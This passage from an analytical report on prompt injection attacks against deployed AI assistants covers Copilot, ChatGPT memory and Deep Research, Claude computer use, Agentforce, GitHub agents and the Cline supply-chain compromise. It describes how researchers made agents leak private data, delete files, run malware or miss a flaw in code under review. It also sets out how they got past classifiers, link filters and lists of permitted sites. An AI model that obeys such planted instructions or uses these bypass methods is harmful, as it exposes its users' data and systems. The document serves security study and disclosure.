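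Microsoft had already blocked the use of images to send data out of Copilot, so Rehberger used a link. He had Copilot write the stolen text into the link in Unicode characters that computers can read but most applications do not display. The user saw an ordinary link, and clicking it sent the hidden text to Rehberger's server.

Rehberger reported the invisible characters to Microsoft on 17 January 2024. A day later, Microsoft rated the problem low severity and closed the report. He submitted the complete attack on 10 February, and Microsoft opened a case within three days. In April it asked for time until the end of May. By July the attack no longer worked, and Copilot seemed to have stopped displaying links. According to Embrace the Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, Microsoft did not answer when he asked how it had fixed the problem, and Copilot would still follow planted instructions.

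Rehberger presented the attack on 24 August and published his account two days later. Another researcher, Michael Bargury, had already shown a separate theft from Copilot that began with a request to summarise an email, at the hacker conference DEF CON. Willison (2024) linked to a video of it on 14 August in *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*.

### ChatGPT memory, September 2024

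OpenAI started testing memory with a small group of ChatGPT users on 13 February 2024, extended it to most paying subscribers on 29 April and gave it to free users in September. In May, Rehberger showed that a shared document or an uploaded image could make ChatGPT store false memories, which then influenced later conversations. An injection could also delete all of the user's memories. Attacks through web pages were harder, because ChatGPT at first did not follow instructions in a page to save memories. Rehberger got around this a few times, but not reliably.

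According to Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT*, OpenAI closed his report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. In June he sent OpenAI a stronger version of the attack, in which a web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to leak everything the user typed from then on. The leak continued in every new conversation, whereas an ordinary image leak ends with the conversation it began in. The image that carried the data could be invisible.

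The leak worked because OpenAI's December 2023 fix protected only the website. The check on image addresses ran inside each application, and the later macOS and Android apps shipped without it. OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024, and Rehberger disclosed the attack on 20 September. Embrace the Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* emphasised that OpenAI had blocked only the route for sending data out, and that an untrusted page could still add memories to ChatGPT.

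Microsoft and OpenAI each dismissed one part of an attack, then fixed the product after Rehberger used that part in a complete attack that stole private data. Prioritizing complete attacks is a sensible use of engineers' time, but a flaw dismissed as minor can become serious when the company adds a feature.

### Claude computer use, October 2024

Anthropic released computer use in public beta on 22 October 2024 (*Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024). The feature let Claude operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the mouse, typing and running commands. Anthropic warned at launch that Claude might encounter injections on the screen. It had trained the model to resist them, but still advised customers to use a separate virtual machine, restrict internet access, limit sensitive data and keep a person involved. Willison (2024) quoted this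 guidance the next day.

The first public exploit came on 24 October, described by Martin (2024) in *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use*, an article for the AI security company HiddenLayer. Martin asked Claude to set up software using a PDF that contained an instruction to delete all the computer's files. Claude recognised the danger and stopped. Martin then disguised the command and added a false assurance that the computer was for security testing, and Claude deleted the files. The attack needed no private data and no way to send anything out, so the three conditions are a poor guide to the risks of assistants that can run commands.

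By 25 October, Rehberger had demonstrated another attack, in which a web page got Claude to run a program designed to give him control of the computer. Claude objected to an instruction on the page to download the program with a typed command, but it followed a much simpler one to click a link and open the file. When it could not find the file at first, it searched for it, then changed the file's permissions and ran it, according to Embrace the Red's *ZombAIs*.

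Neither account mentions a fix like those Google and Slack made. There was probably little Anthropic could have closed off, because downloading and running programs was part of the feature. Its main response was the advice it had already given, which would have limited the damage in both cases, but only if customers followed it. Both tests ran in a setup that Anthropic supplied for trying the feature, so they caused no losses.

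### How quickly the exploits came

The table gives the first public exploit for each feature. For the two office products, it includes only exploits that extracted data. Where a feature reached users in stages, the first interval starts at the wider release. Some exploit dates are the dates Willison linked to the work, so the true interval may be a day or several days shorter.

| Feature | Launch | First public exploit | Days between |
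|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins | 12 May 2023 for paying subscribers; 23 March for a waitlist | 15 May 2023, altered answers; 19 May, stolen email | 3 and 7; from the waitlist, 53 and 57 |
| Google Bard Extensions | 19 September 2023 | 4 November 2023, stolen conversation | 46 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 1 November 2023 for large companies | 14 August 2024, stolen data | 287 |
| ChatGPT memory | 29 April 2024 for paying subscribers; 13 February for a test group | Second half of May 2024, false memories; 20 September, continuous theft | 18–32 and 144; from the test, 94–108 and 220 |
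| Slack AI | 14 February 2024 for large companies | 20 August 2024, stolen key | 188 |
| Claude computer use | 22 October 2024 | 24 October 2024, deleted files | 2 |

Researchers could move quickly because most of the techniques they needed already existed. Rehberger first tested Bard by asking it to summarise YouTube videos he had already prepared for other chatbots. The image-based data leak worked, with adjustments, on ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Bard. Researchers spent most of their new effort getting around obstacles specific to one product, such as Google's list of trusted sites.

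The intervals are long partly because researchers wait to publish. Rehberger reported the Bard flaw on the day Google launched Extensions, so he spent almost all of the 46 days in the table waiting for a fix and a conference. He had a complete attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot 101 days after its launch and kept it private for another 196 days. Access probably mattered too. Anyone could try computer use for the price of some model usage, whereas Slack AI and Copilot were first sold to large organisations.

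This is good evidence for part of the weak form of the deployment claim, which is that working exploits appear once products offer something to steal. Makers acknowledged several flaws by repairing them, and the thefts used the access the new features provided. But the sample is small and far from random. Rehberger found or helped to find exploits in five of the six products, so the intervals depend heavily on what one person chose to test. The table also includes only products that somebody broke, as does Willison's longer list of 14 examples from April 2023 to February 2025, so neither can show how many assistants researchers tested without success.

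The intervals cannot show how soon criminals would follow, because demonstrating an attack is easier than profiting from it. A researcher can plant the data, play the victim, click the link and try ten times, and needs only one success for a talk or a reward. A thief needs a stranger who uses the right product, has something valuable in it and asks a question that leads the assistant to retrieve the planted text. The attacks on Slack AI and Copilot also required the victim to click a link. To be worth the effort, an attack must earn the thief more than ordinary phishing emails, which also work on people with no AI assistant.

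Some of the published attacks were of little use to criminals. Rehberger described his thefts from Bard, Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT's memory only after the makers had closed the routes by which the data left, so anyone who copied them would probably have got nothing. Other attacks became public while they still worked. Slack announced its patch a day after PromptArmor's post, and Martin and Rehberger published their attacks on Claude computer use within days of its release, with no sign of a fix. The image leak in ChatGPT gave criminals the clearest opportunity for theft, because the product was popular and the method was public and unfixed for about eight months, from April to December 2023. It is difficult to say whether any criminals used it, because victims would have seen at most an odd picture in a chat window, and the record of the theft would have been on the thief's own server.

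## EchoLeak and later flaws in office and chat assistants

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, an AI security company, found they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft that month. The victim did not have to ask Copilot about the planted message or click a link, both of which Rehberger's 2024 attack on the same product had required.

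*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case from public material without repeating the attack. By the paper's timeline, Microsoft began repairs in April and completed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June, Microsoft published a CVE record, CVE-2025-32711, and Aim published its research. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government catalogue that adds its own assessments to CVE records, scored it 7.5, according to GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database. Both Microsoft and the NVD judged that the attack was easy, needed no action by the victim and exposed sensitive data. Microsoft also thought the attack could reach beyond Copilot and slightly compromise data integrity.

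### How the email got in and the data got out

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches their mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats, and adds whatever seems relevant to the text it gives the model. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets Copilot answer questions using company information that wasn't in the model's training data. It also means that a stranger with no access to Copilot can influence what it reads by sending an email.

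Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives Aim's own account of the attack. An attacker cannot control what an employee asks Copilot, so the researchers wrote an email that would seem relevant to many routine workplace questions. In their tests, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia does not say how often.

Microsoft's first safeguard was a classifier trained to recognise injections and stop them from reaching Copilot's main model. The researchers got past it by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the employee. An email that asks a colleague to do something can look just like one that asks an AI assistant to do it. Ravia thinks such messages are inherently hard to catch, partly because developers have few good collections of real injections to train on.

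Once Copilot had retrieved the email, nothing stopped the stranger's text from directing the model to the company's own documents. Ravia calls this an "LLM Scope Violation" and considers it the core of the attack. His comparison with older software is essentially the confused deputy problem that David C later described.

To get the data out, the researchers had Copilot write a link to their server with the stolen text in the address. Microsoft had programmed Copilot to remove outside links from its answers, but the filter missed some valid ways of writing them, so the attack worked if the user clicked the link. The filter had the same gap for images, so the researchers switched to the image leak that had worked on earlier chatbots, which required no click.

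The browser then blocked the image because, as with Bard, it could load images only from a list of permitted sites. The list included many of Microsoft's own services, so the researchers looked for one that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but it required the victim to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site. A service in Teams didn't require this. The browser sent Teams a request containing the stolen text, and Teams passed it on to the researchers' server.

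Copilot normally cites the sources of its answers. The email contained an instruction not to mention the email itself, so the victim would have seen an ordinary answer and perhaps a broken image.

The attack could take any text that Copilot gave the model, including retrieved documents and earlier parts of the conversation, but not everything in the victim's account. The attacker needed the victim to ask a question that brought something valuable into the conversation, and would not know in advance what it would be.

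### In what sense EchoLeak was first

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. "Real-world" here means that the researchers attacked the live service that Microsoft's customers used. There is no known case of anyone using the flaw against a customer. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft stated in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw. CISA entered "none" for exploitation in the CVE record on 14 June 2025.

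Microsoft was in a good position to check, because the last step of the attack passed through its own Teams service. But neither Ravia nor the CVE record explains how Microsoft reached its conclusion, and CISA made its entry only three days after the flaw became public. The evidence is reasonably good, but weaker than a published search of the logs would be. Reddy and Gujral overstate what happened when they describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to steal data from a production system, because the only known thefts were the researchers' own tests.

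Although the attack was zero-click, it stole data only when the victim asked Copilot a question that led the assistant to retrieve the email. "Zero-click" can suggest something stronger, such as attacks that take over a phone as soon as a message arrives. The difference is small for an employee who uses Copilot all day, but the email would have done nothing to one who never uses it.

Whether EchoLeak was the first attack of its kind depends on how narrowly one defines the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported it as a "world first". Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of thefts already seen in a dozen products. Rehberger's 2023 theft through ChatGPT's plugins also needed no click, but the victim had to ask ChatGPT to read the planted page. Ravia's most careful version of the claim is consistent with these earlier cases. He calls EchoLeak the first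 zero-click attack on a widely used generative AI product that neither relied on specific user behaviour nor restricted what data an attacker could take.

Earlier attacks were limited because the attacker had to get the victim to point the assistant at the planted text. With EchoLeak, an attacker could send the text to many employees and wait. This made the attack more useful to criminals, although none is known to have used it.

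### Mail, invitations and web forms

On 18 June 2025, a week after Aim's publication, the security company Radware reported a related flaw to OpenAI. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode launched in February that spends up to half an hour gathering material for a report. Users could connect Deep Research to Gmail.

In Radware's test, the attacker sent an email with instructions in hidden text. The user then asked the agent to research the day's emails about a new employee. The agent read the planted message, found the employee's name and address in another email, and sent them to the attacker's server by opening a URL.

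The researchers needed many attempts. The agent refused plain requests and some disguised ones, and it sometimes contacted the server without sending the data. Radware reports that the final version succeeded every time in repeated tests, but does not say how many it ran. Like EchoLeak, the attack required no click, but the user had to start a suitable task.

In EchoLeak the victim's browser sent the data out, but in ShadowLeak OpenAI's servers did. The user saw nothing unusual, and an employer monitoring its network would have seen no transfer. OpenAI's check on image addresses did not stop this, because the agent opened the address itself, and Radware found no comparable limit on which addresses the agent could open. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware and acknowledged it on 3 September. The OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables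 Gmail Data Theft* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes the flaw as one that could have led to harm.

Strangers can also inject prompts through calendar invitations. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair put instructions in an invitation that took effect when the user asked Google's Gemini assistant about their schedule. Their attacks included deleting calendar events, leaking information from email and operating devices in a connected home. Google introduced new defences after they reported the work. The attacks went beyond the harms that Greshake and colleagues had listed in 2023, because an assistant that controls a heating system or a window can affect people who are not using it.

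An attacker who uses a company's public web form does not need an employee's address. Noma Security reported a flaw of this kind, ForcedLeak, to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). It affected companies that used Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, with Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns enquiries from a public website into sales records. An attacker could write instructions in the form's description field (Dataconomy, 2025). The agent would follow these instructions later, when an employee used it for normal work (Nudge Security, *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce*, 2025). It could then send customer records to the attacker.

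The data could be sent out because Salesforce's list of permitted sites included an expired domain that an attacker could have acquired. Salesforce regained the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, quoted a company spokesperson as saying that the patches prevent agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. The severity score of 9.4 came from Noma, which discovered the flaw.

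Microsoft had a similar problem in Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. Capsule Security found that instructions submitted through a SharePoint form could make an agent send data to an attacker's server, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). Microsoft deployed a patch on 15 January 2026, according to *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*. MITRE's CVE record, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), followed a week later and lists the flaw as CVE-2026-21520, with a score of 7.5 and no user action required. Capsule's findings became public in April, about seven months after ForcedLeak, and also covered public sales forms in Agentforce.

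How much such a flaw exposes depends on the agent each customer has built. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, described a separate test in which researchers built their own agent in Copilot Studio and made it leak data without a user clicking anything. Microsoft rated that flaw critical and fixed it within two months. The researchers showed that the platform allowed such an agent, but not how many customers had one with similar access.

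### Prompts delivered by a clicked link

Varonis, a data security company, found three flaws in Microsoft's Copilot products. To start an attack on any of them, the attacker writes a prompt into the address of a genuine Microsoft page and sends the link to the victim. When the victim clicks it, the page opens under the victim's login and Copilot carries out the prompt as if the victim had typed it. Varonis calls this parameter-to-prompt injection.

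Culafi (2026), in *Copilot 'SearchLeak' Attack*, classed the technique as a little-known subset of indirect prompt injection. The victim is an innocent user, as in other indirect attacks, but the application itself presents the attacker's words as the user's request, so the model does not mistake a document for a command. These cases are therefore better counted separately from attacks through content that the assistant reads. They are also easier to prevent, at least in principle, because the maker can require the user to approve a prompt that arrives in a link. That would not work for an email or a web page, since the assistant has to read those to do its job.

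Varonis found the first of the three, Reprompt, in the consumer version of Copilot. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the attack got around Copilot's safeguards by asking for the same thing twice. The researchers expected stronger protection in the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot, but a prompt in a link worked there too. They named this second flaw SearchLeak.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains how the data left. Copilot neutralised web code, including images, only after an answer was complete. The page displayed the answer while the model was still writing it, so the browser requested the image before the protection took effect. As in EchoLeak, the list of permitted sites included a Microsoft service, this time Bing's, that would fetch an outside address. In the demonstration, Copilot sent out the subject line of an email. Subject lines are short, but some services put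 login codes in them. Varonis warned that an attacker could also reach meeting details and company files.

Microsoft published the record for SearchLeak, CVE-2026-42824, on 4 June 2026. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates it critical but scores it 6.5. NVD scored it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Microsoft's ratings for SearchLeak match NVD's ratings for EchoLeak except that SearchLeak requires the user to act, which lowers the score from 7.5 to 6.5.

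The third flaw, CoSnitch, also affected the consumer version. An attacker could use it to reach Gmail, Google Drive, calendars and other accounts that the victim had connected to Copilot. An undocumented setting in the link made the prompt run as soon as the page loaded. The researchers learned of the setting from Copilot, which described it while explaining why prompts could not run automatically. Copilot then sent the data out by opening a web address, much as ChatGPT had in ShadowLeak, and kept doing so even if the victim closed the page at once.

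CoSnitch also included a true indirect injection. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a prepared web page, hidden text on the page could add instructions to Copilot's long-term memory. The instructions would stay there until the user deleted them, as in Rehberger's 2024 attack on ChatGPT's memory.

Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released the patches about eight months later, on 18 August 2026. In its advisory for CVE-2026-24301, Microsoft credited three people with reporting the flaw, including a Microsoft employee and someone from Varonis. The separate credits suggest that they found it independently, in which case a criminal could plausibly have found it during those months too. Varonis has since described RovoBlast, a one-click flaw in an assistant made by another company, Atlassian.

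### The cases compared

The last three rows of the table list the flaws that deliver the prompt through a clicked link. Scores are Microsoft's unless the table gives another source.

| Flaw and product | How the instructions arrived | What the user had to do | Data at risk | CVE and score | Known hostile use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Ask a work question that led Copilot to the email | Retrieved messages and files, chat history | CVE-2025-32711; 9.3 | None, according to Microsoft |
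| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research | Email | Start a research task covering the mailbox | Email | None named by Radware | None reported |
| ForcedLeak, Salesforce Agentforce | Public sales form | Use the agent for normal work | Customer records | None named; 9.4 from Noma | None reported |
| Calendar research, Google Gemini | Calendar invitation | Ask about their schedule | Email and calendar; also control of home devices | None named | None reported |
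| Copilot Studio | SharePoint form | Nothing | Whatever the customer's agent could reach | CVE-2026-21520; 7.5 | None, according to CISA in January 2026 |
| Reprompt, consumer Copilot | **Clicked link** | Click | Data in a personal Copilot account | None named by Varonis | None reported |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | **Clicked link** | Click | Email, calendar, company files | CVE-2026-42824; 6.5 | None, according to Microsoft |
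| CoSnitch, consumer Copilot | **Clicked link**; a web page for the attack on memory | Click, or ask for a summary of the page | Connected accounts, chat history, memory | CVE-2026-24301; 8.8 | None, according to Microsoft and Varonis |

Microsoft's products account for five of the eight rows, but this is only weak evidence that they are less secure than the others. For transparency, Microsoft publishes CVE records even for flaws it has already fixed on its own servers, which makes its flaws easier to find. Its office assistant also attracts researchers because it can search company data.

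Most of these flaws were found by security companies that sell protection against this type of attack, so they have a commercial reason to describe each discovery as new and severe. Aim called its discovery a "first", and Noma gave its own a high severity score. The makers' repairs are better evidence that the flaws were real, and the conditions in the third and fourth columns are a better guide to severity than the scores.

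### The conditions that recur

All the assistants could reach private data or act on the user's behalf, and outsiders could get text to them. In several cases the last protection was a list of permitted sites, and it failed because a site on the list could pass data to an attacker. Teams let data through in EchoLeak, as did Bing in SearchLeak and one of Google's domains in Bard in 2023, and an expired domain could have done so in ForcedLeak. Microsoft finished repairing EchoLeak in May 2025, and a year later it had to close a similar gap in another of its services. A maker has to check every service on such a list, because an attacker needs only one that passes data on.

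ShadowLeak and CoSnitch did not depend on these lists because the assistant could open web addresses itself. Opening them is a basic function of a research assistant, and blocking it would remove much of the product's value. The request also comes from the maker's servers instead of the victim's computer, which changes who can detect a theft.

Another weakness in EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, SearchLeak and CoSnitch was that the assistant used the victim's access to private data and sent some of it out without asking for confirmation. Zapier had added a confirmation step to its ChatGPT plugin in 2023 to prevent this. Makers have an incentive to avoid such steps because an assistant that keeps asking for approval saves its user less time.

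The attacks on Copilot and Deep Research also took more work than the early attacks on ChatGPT's plugins, because by 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI had added defences and the researchers had to get past several of them in turn. A criminal would have to do the same work, and the attack would fail everywhere as soon as the maker updated its servers. A flaw in ordinary software, by contrast, remains useful against every customer who has not installed the update. This may be one reason criminals have preferred other methods, although none of these cases tests that explanation directly.

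The cases add considerable evidence for the weak form of the deployment claim. Working exploits appeared in assistants from four large makers and used the access that made those products valuable. Radware reported ShadowLeak only about four months after Deep Research launched. The cases do not support the strong form, because none has a known victim. CISA also recorded no exploitation of CVE-2026-24299, another Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw from March 2026, according to GCVE (2026).

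That absence is stronger evidence in some cases than in others. Microsoft could look for traces of EchoLeak and SearchLeak in its own service records, if it kept them. With ShadowLeak, only OpenAI could have seen the data leave, and Radware's account does not mention a search for earlier victims. Varonis warns that CoSnitch's changes to memory would leave no log entry that a company's security tools would flag, so a victim would probably have noticed them only by checking the list in Copilot's memory settings.

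## Coding agents and the Cline compromise

Researchers who attacked office assistants obtained emails, files and login codes. A coding agent, which writes and tests software for a programmer, lets an attacker do more because it has to run programs to do its job. An injection can make it do almost anything the programmer could do on the same computer. Attacks on Claude computer use showed this in October 2024, though only in a trial setup. During 2025, researchers found similar attacks on agents that programmers used for everyday work.

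Suppose Nadia maintains a small open-source program on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Anyone with an account can open an issue (a public message about a bug) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). When Nadia asks her agent to fix the latest bugs, it reads text that strangers have written. The agent can also use the access tokens on her computer, which work like passwords, because it needs them to fetch her private code and upload changes. It can also run commands, and an ordinary command can send a file anywhere, whereas researchers had to find a gap in an image filter to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. If Nadia publishes her program, a harmful change made on her computer can reach everyone who installs it.

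### From leaked files to running code

An attack on GitHub's own tools in May 2025 was still a theft of data. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack through GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to other software. The server gives an agent access to its user's repositories, the folders that hold each project's code. The researchers set up an account with several private repositories and a public one containing a Pacman game. They posted an issue containing a prompt injection on the public repository, then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Anthropic's desktop app, to look at the open issues. Claude read the planted issue, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request that anyone could read. The published information included the names of private projects, the demo user's salary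 and a plan to move to South America.

By default, the app asks the user to approve each tool call, but Invariant Labs noted that many people choose to always allow them. No component had malfunctioned, so Invariant Labs did not blame GitHub's code and thought GitHub could not solve the problem alone. In August, GitHub (2025) added a check to the server that looks for credentials in tool calls involving public repositories. The check would stop an agent from publishing an access token, but probably not a salary.

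Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval before running most commands but could freely run those on a list of commands considered safe. The list was too broad, so a prompt injection could make the agent read a file and send its contents over the network without approval. Anthropic fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-55284, in version 1.0.4.

GitHub Copilot had a more serious flaw. By 2025 it had grown from a tool that suggested code into an agent that could edit files and run commands. It asked the user before running a command, but not before changing a file in the project folder. Embrace the Red's *GitHub Copilot* explains that Rehberger noticed the folder could also hold the editor's own settings, including one that turned off all requests for approval. He put instructions in a source code file and had Copilot work on that file. Copilot changed the setting and then opened the calculator,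 a traditional harmless way to prove that an attacker can run any program. He then made it download malware that put the computer under a remote server's control.

Rehberger also tried writing the instructions in invisible characters, which worked several times but often failed. He pointed out that a hijacked agent could copy the injected instructions into other projects, where other developers would download them. Greshake and colleagues had predicted in 2023 that injections would spread through email, and this would let them spread through shared code as well.

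He reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, fixed it in its August updates. Microsoft told him it was already tracking the problem. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had also reported it, and another researcher, Ari Marzuk, seems to have found it too. Microsoft scored the flaw 7.8 out of 10 for severity in MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the record for CVE-2025-53773. CISA listed exploitation as "none" on 13 August, only one day after the record appeared.

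The code editor Cursor had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-54135. Cursor asked for approval before editing certain settings files but not before creating them. If a project lacked one of these files, an injection could make the agent create it and use it to start a program.

The technology news site The Stack reported that GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin had found that outside data could hijack Copilot's chat in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, and at worst let an attacker run code. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted his attacks best, but he could still trick it reliably. He thought better models might eventually need fewer confirmations, but that for now users had to watch what the agent did.

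### Agents with nobody watching

Many software projects run unsupervised agents in their build pipeline, the automated system that tests proposed changes and publishes new versions. On GitHub, the owners write a workflow, a file of steps that GitHub runs on a temporary machine whenever a certain event occurs, such as the opening of a new issue. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each supply a ready-made step that runs their agent. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's step, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's. These counts do not show how many of the workflows let a stranger start the agent, because owners can require approval first.

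GitInject is a program for attacking such workflows under real conditions. For each test, it creates a new GitHub repository, installs a workflow, posts the attack as an outsider would and lets GitHub run the agent. It then checks the result, such as whether an access token appeared in a public comment, and deletes the repository. For attacks meant to make an agent overlook a flaw in code it was reviewing, a language model judged whether the agent had missed it, and the researchers checked every verdict.

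Isbarov and colleagues tried eleven attacks on five workflows that used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent. They ran each attack five times. Each company's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated high severity.

The most effective attacks used an instruction file. Coding agents look in the project folder for a file of guidance from the owner, such as how to run the tests. To review a pull request, the workflow downloads the proposed version of the project, including any instruction file the stranger added. The agent loads that file as the owner's guidance before it starts the review. As with Varonis's attacks through links, the software gives the attacker's words a trusted role, so the model has little chance of detecting that they came from outside.

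In one test, a pull request added a security module with a subtle weakness and an instruction file that told the reviewer to leave that kind of code to another team. Claude reviewed the module and raised only points unrelated to security. Without the instruction file, it reported the weakness.

The table shows how many attacks succeeded against each model. It excludes an attack that only runs up the owner's bill for using the model.

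| Model | Through issue or pull request text | Through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

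Six of the nine models resisted every attack in ordinary text, but only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the instruction files. Training can therefore help even when the software presents a stranger's file as the owner's. Relying on training would be risky, though, because Gemini 3.1 Pro still followed both files. The researchers also repeated two of the Claude Code attacks on GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The instruction file worked in all five runs of each attack on each site.

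GitInject also casts doubt on tests that only imitate an agent's tools. The paper compares its results with those of three simulators on 69 possible attack routes, 14 of which worked on GitHub. AgentDojo, a widely used test of agent security, missed 10 of the 14 and wrongly predicted that 8 of the others would work. InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14. A command that searches for a stored credential finds nothing in a simulator, because nobody has put one there, but it may find one on GitHub's machines. Isbarov and colleagues note that these simulators were not designed to copy a build pipeline.

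In tests, nine attacks that arrive in pull requests all worked on undefended workflows. A setting that keeps GitHub's access token from staying on the machine's disk cut the successful attacks to six without making the agent less useful. Also restricting the agent's tools and removing instruction files from the download cut them to two, but the agent could then complete only four of five ordinary reviews. One of the remaining attacks won approval through the text of the pull request, and the other ran up the bill. Refusing to review work by anyone outside a trusted list stopped all nine, but it also denied automated review to outside contributors.

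The results show that these attacks are possible, but they don't measure how often attackers would succeed. Google's standard workflow keeps a project's secrets away from outsiders' pull requests, and the researchers changed this setting to test for theft. They also ran each attack only five times, and they calculated that an attack that failed every time might still work up to 43% of the time. A compromise at Cline earlier in the year is better evidence of what can happen outside a test.

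### How an issue title could reach Cline's users

On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow that had Claude read and answer every new issue in its GitHub repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue. The workflow put the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt and allowed Claude to run commands.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found the flaw within days. Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) explains how an attacker could use it to publish a false version of Cline:

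1. An injection in an issue's title makes Claude install a program of the attacker's choosing on the temporary machine.
2. That program tampers with the build cache, a store of files that a project's workflows share to save time.
3. A separate workflow, which publishes a test version of Cline every night, loads the altered files and hands its publishing credentials to the attacker.

The temporary machine that ran Claude held no publishing credentials, so the attacker had to use the cache to reach them. The credentials for nightly releases could also publish the ordinary version of Cline, which had reached five million installations, many of them set to update automatically.

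Khan tried the injection on his own copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5, the model that Cline used, followed it every time. In GitInject, three other Claude models resisted every attack through issue and pull request text, possibly because the requests were different. Some of GitInject's attacks told the agent to reveal a credential, which looks suspicious. Khan's issue title told Claude to install a helper program before continuing its work, which programmers do all the time. A model that refuses an obvious theft may still carry out a request that looks routine, much as EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier because it was worded like an ordinary request to an employee.

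### From private report to bad release

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He followed up on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, including by direct message to Cline's chief executive, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. It later told him that its slow response had been "unacceptable".

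On 10 February, someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to have credentials for Cline that still worked. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had cancelled all the old credentials, checked every release since 21 December and found nothing unauthorised.

But Cline had deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry programmers use to install JavaScript software. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company had checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one.

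At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change was an added script that installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent. Likhith (2026) reports in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that a monitoring system run by the security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked 2.3.0 as withdrawn at 11:30, about eight hours after its release. Likhith put the number of downloads at about 4,000.

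The bad release came 58 days after Cline introduced the workflow and 8 days after Khan's disclosure. Cline removed the workflow within half an hour after Khan's article was published. If the workflow was the way in, the attacker therefore cannot have read the article and used the method before Cline reacted. Any theft through the workflow must have happened before the end of 9 February.

### What Cline confirmed and what investigators inferred

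Cline confirmed that its workflow was open to prompt injection, that the workflow shared a cache with the nightly workflow, and that an attacker could have used the cache to reach the publishing credentials. It also confirmed that it had failed to cancel the exposed npm token and that an outsider used this token for the bad release. Its account does not establish how the token was taken. *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026), by another security company, SafeDep, likewise noted that nobody had publicly confirmed the exact method.

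Other accounts made stronger claims. The Hacker News (2026) said that the attack Khan had described was "exactly what happened", although it also reported that nobody knew who was behind the release. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) said more cautiously that an unknown actor "reportedly" used the injection and the cache.

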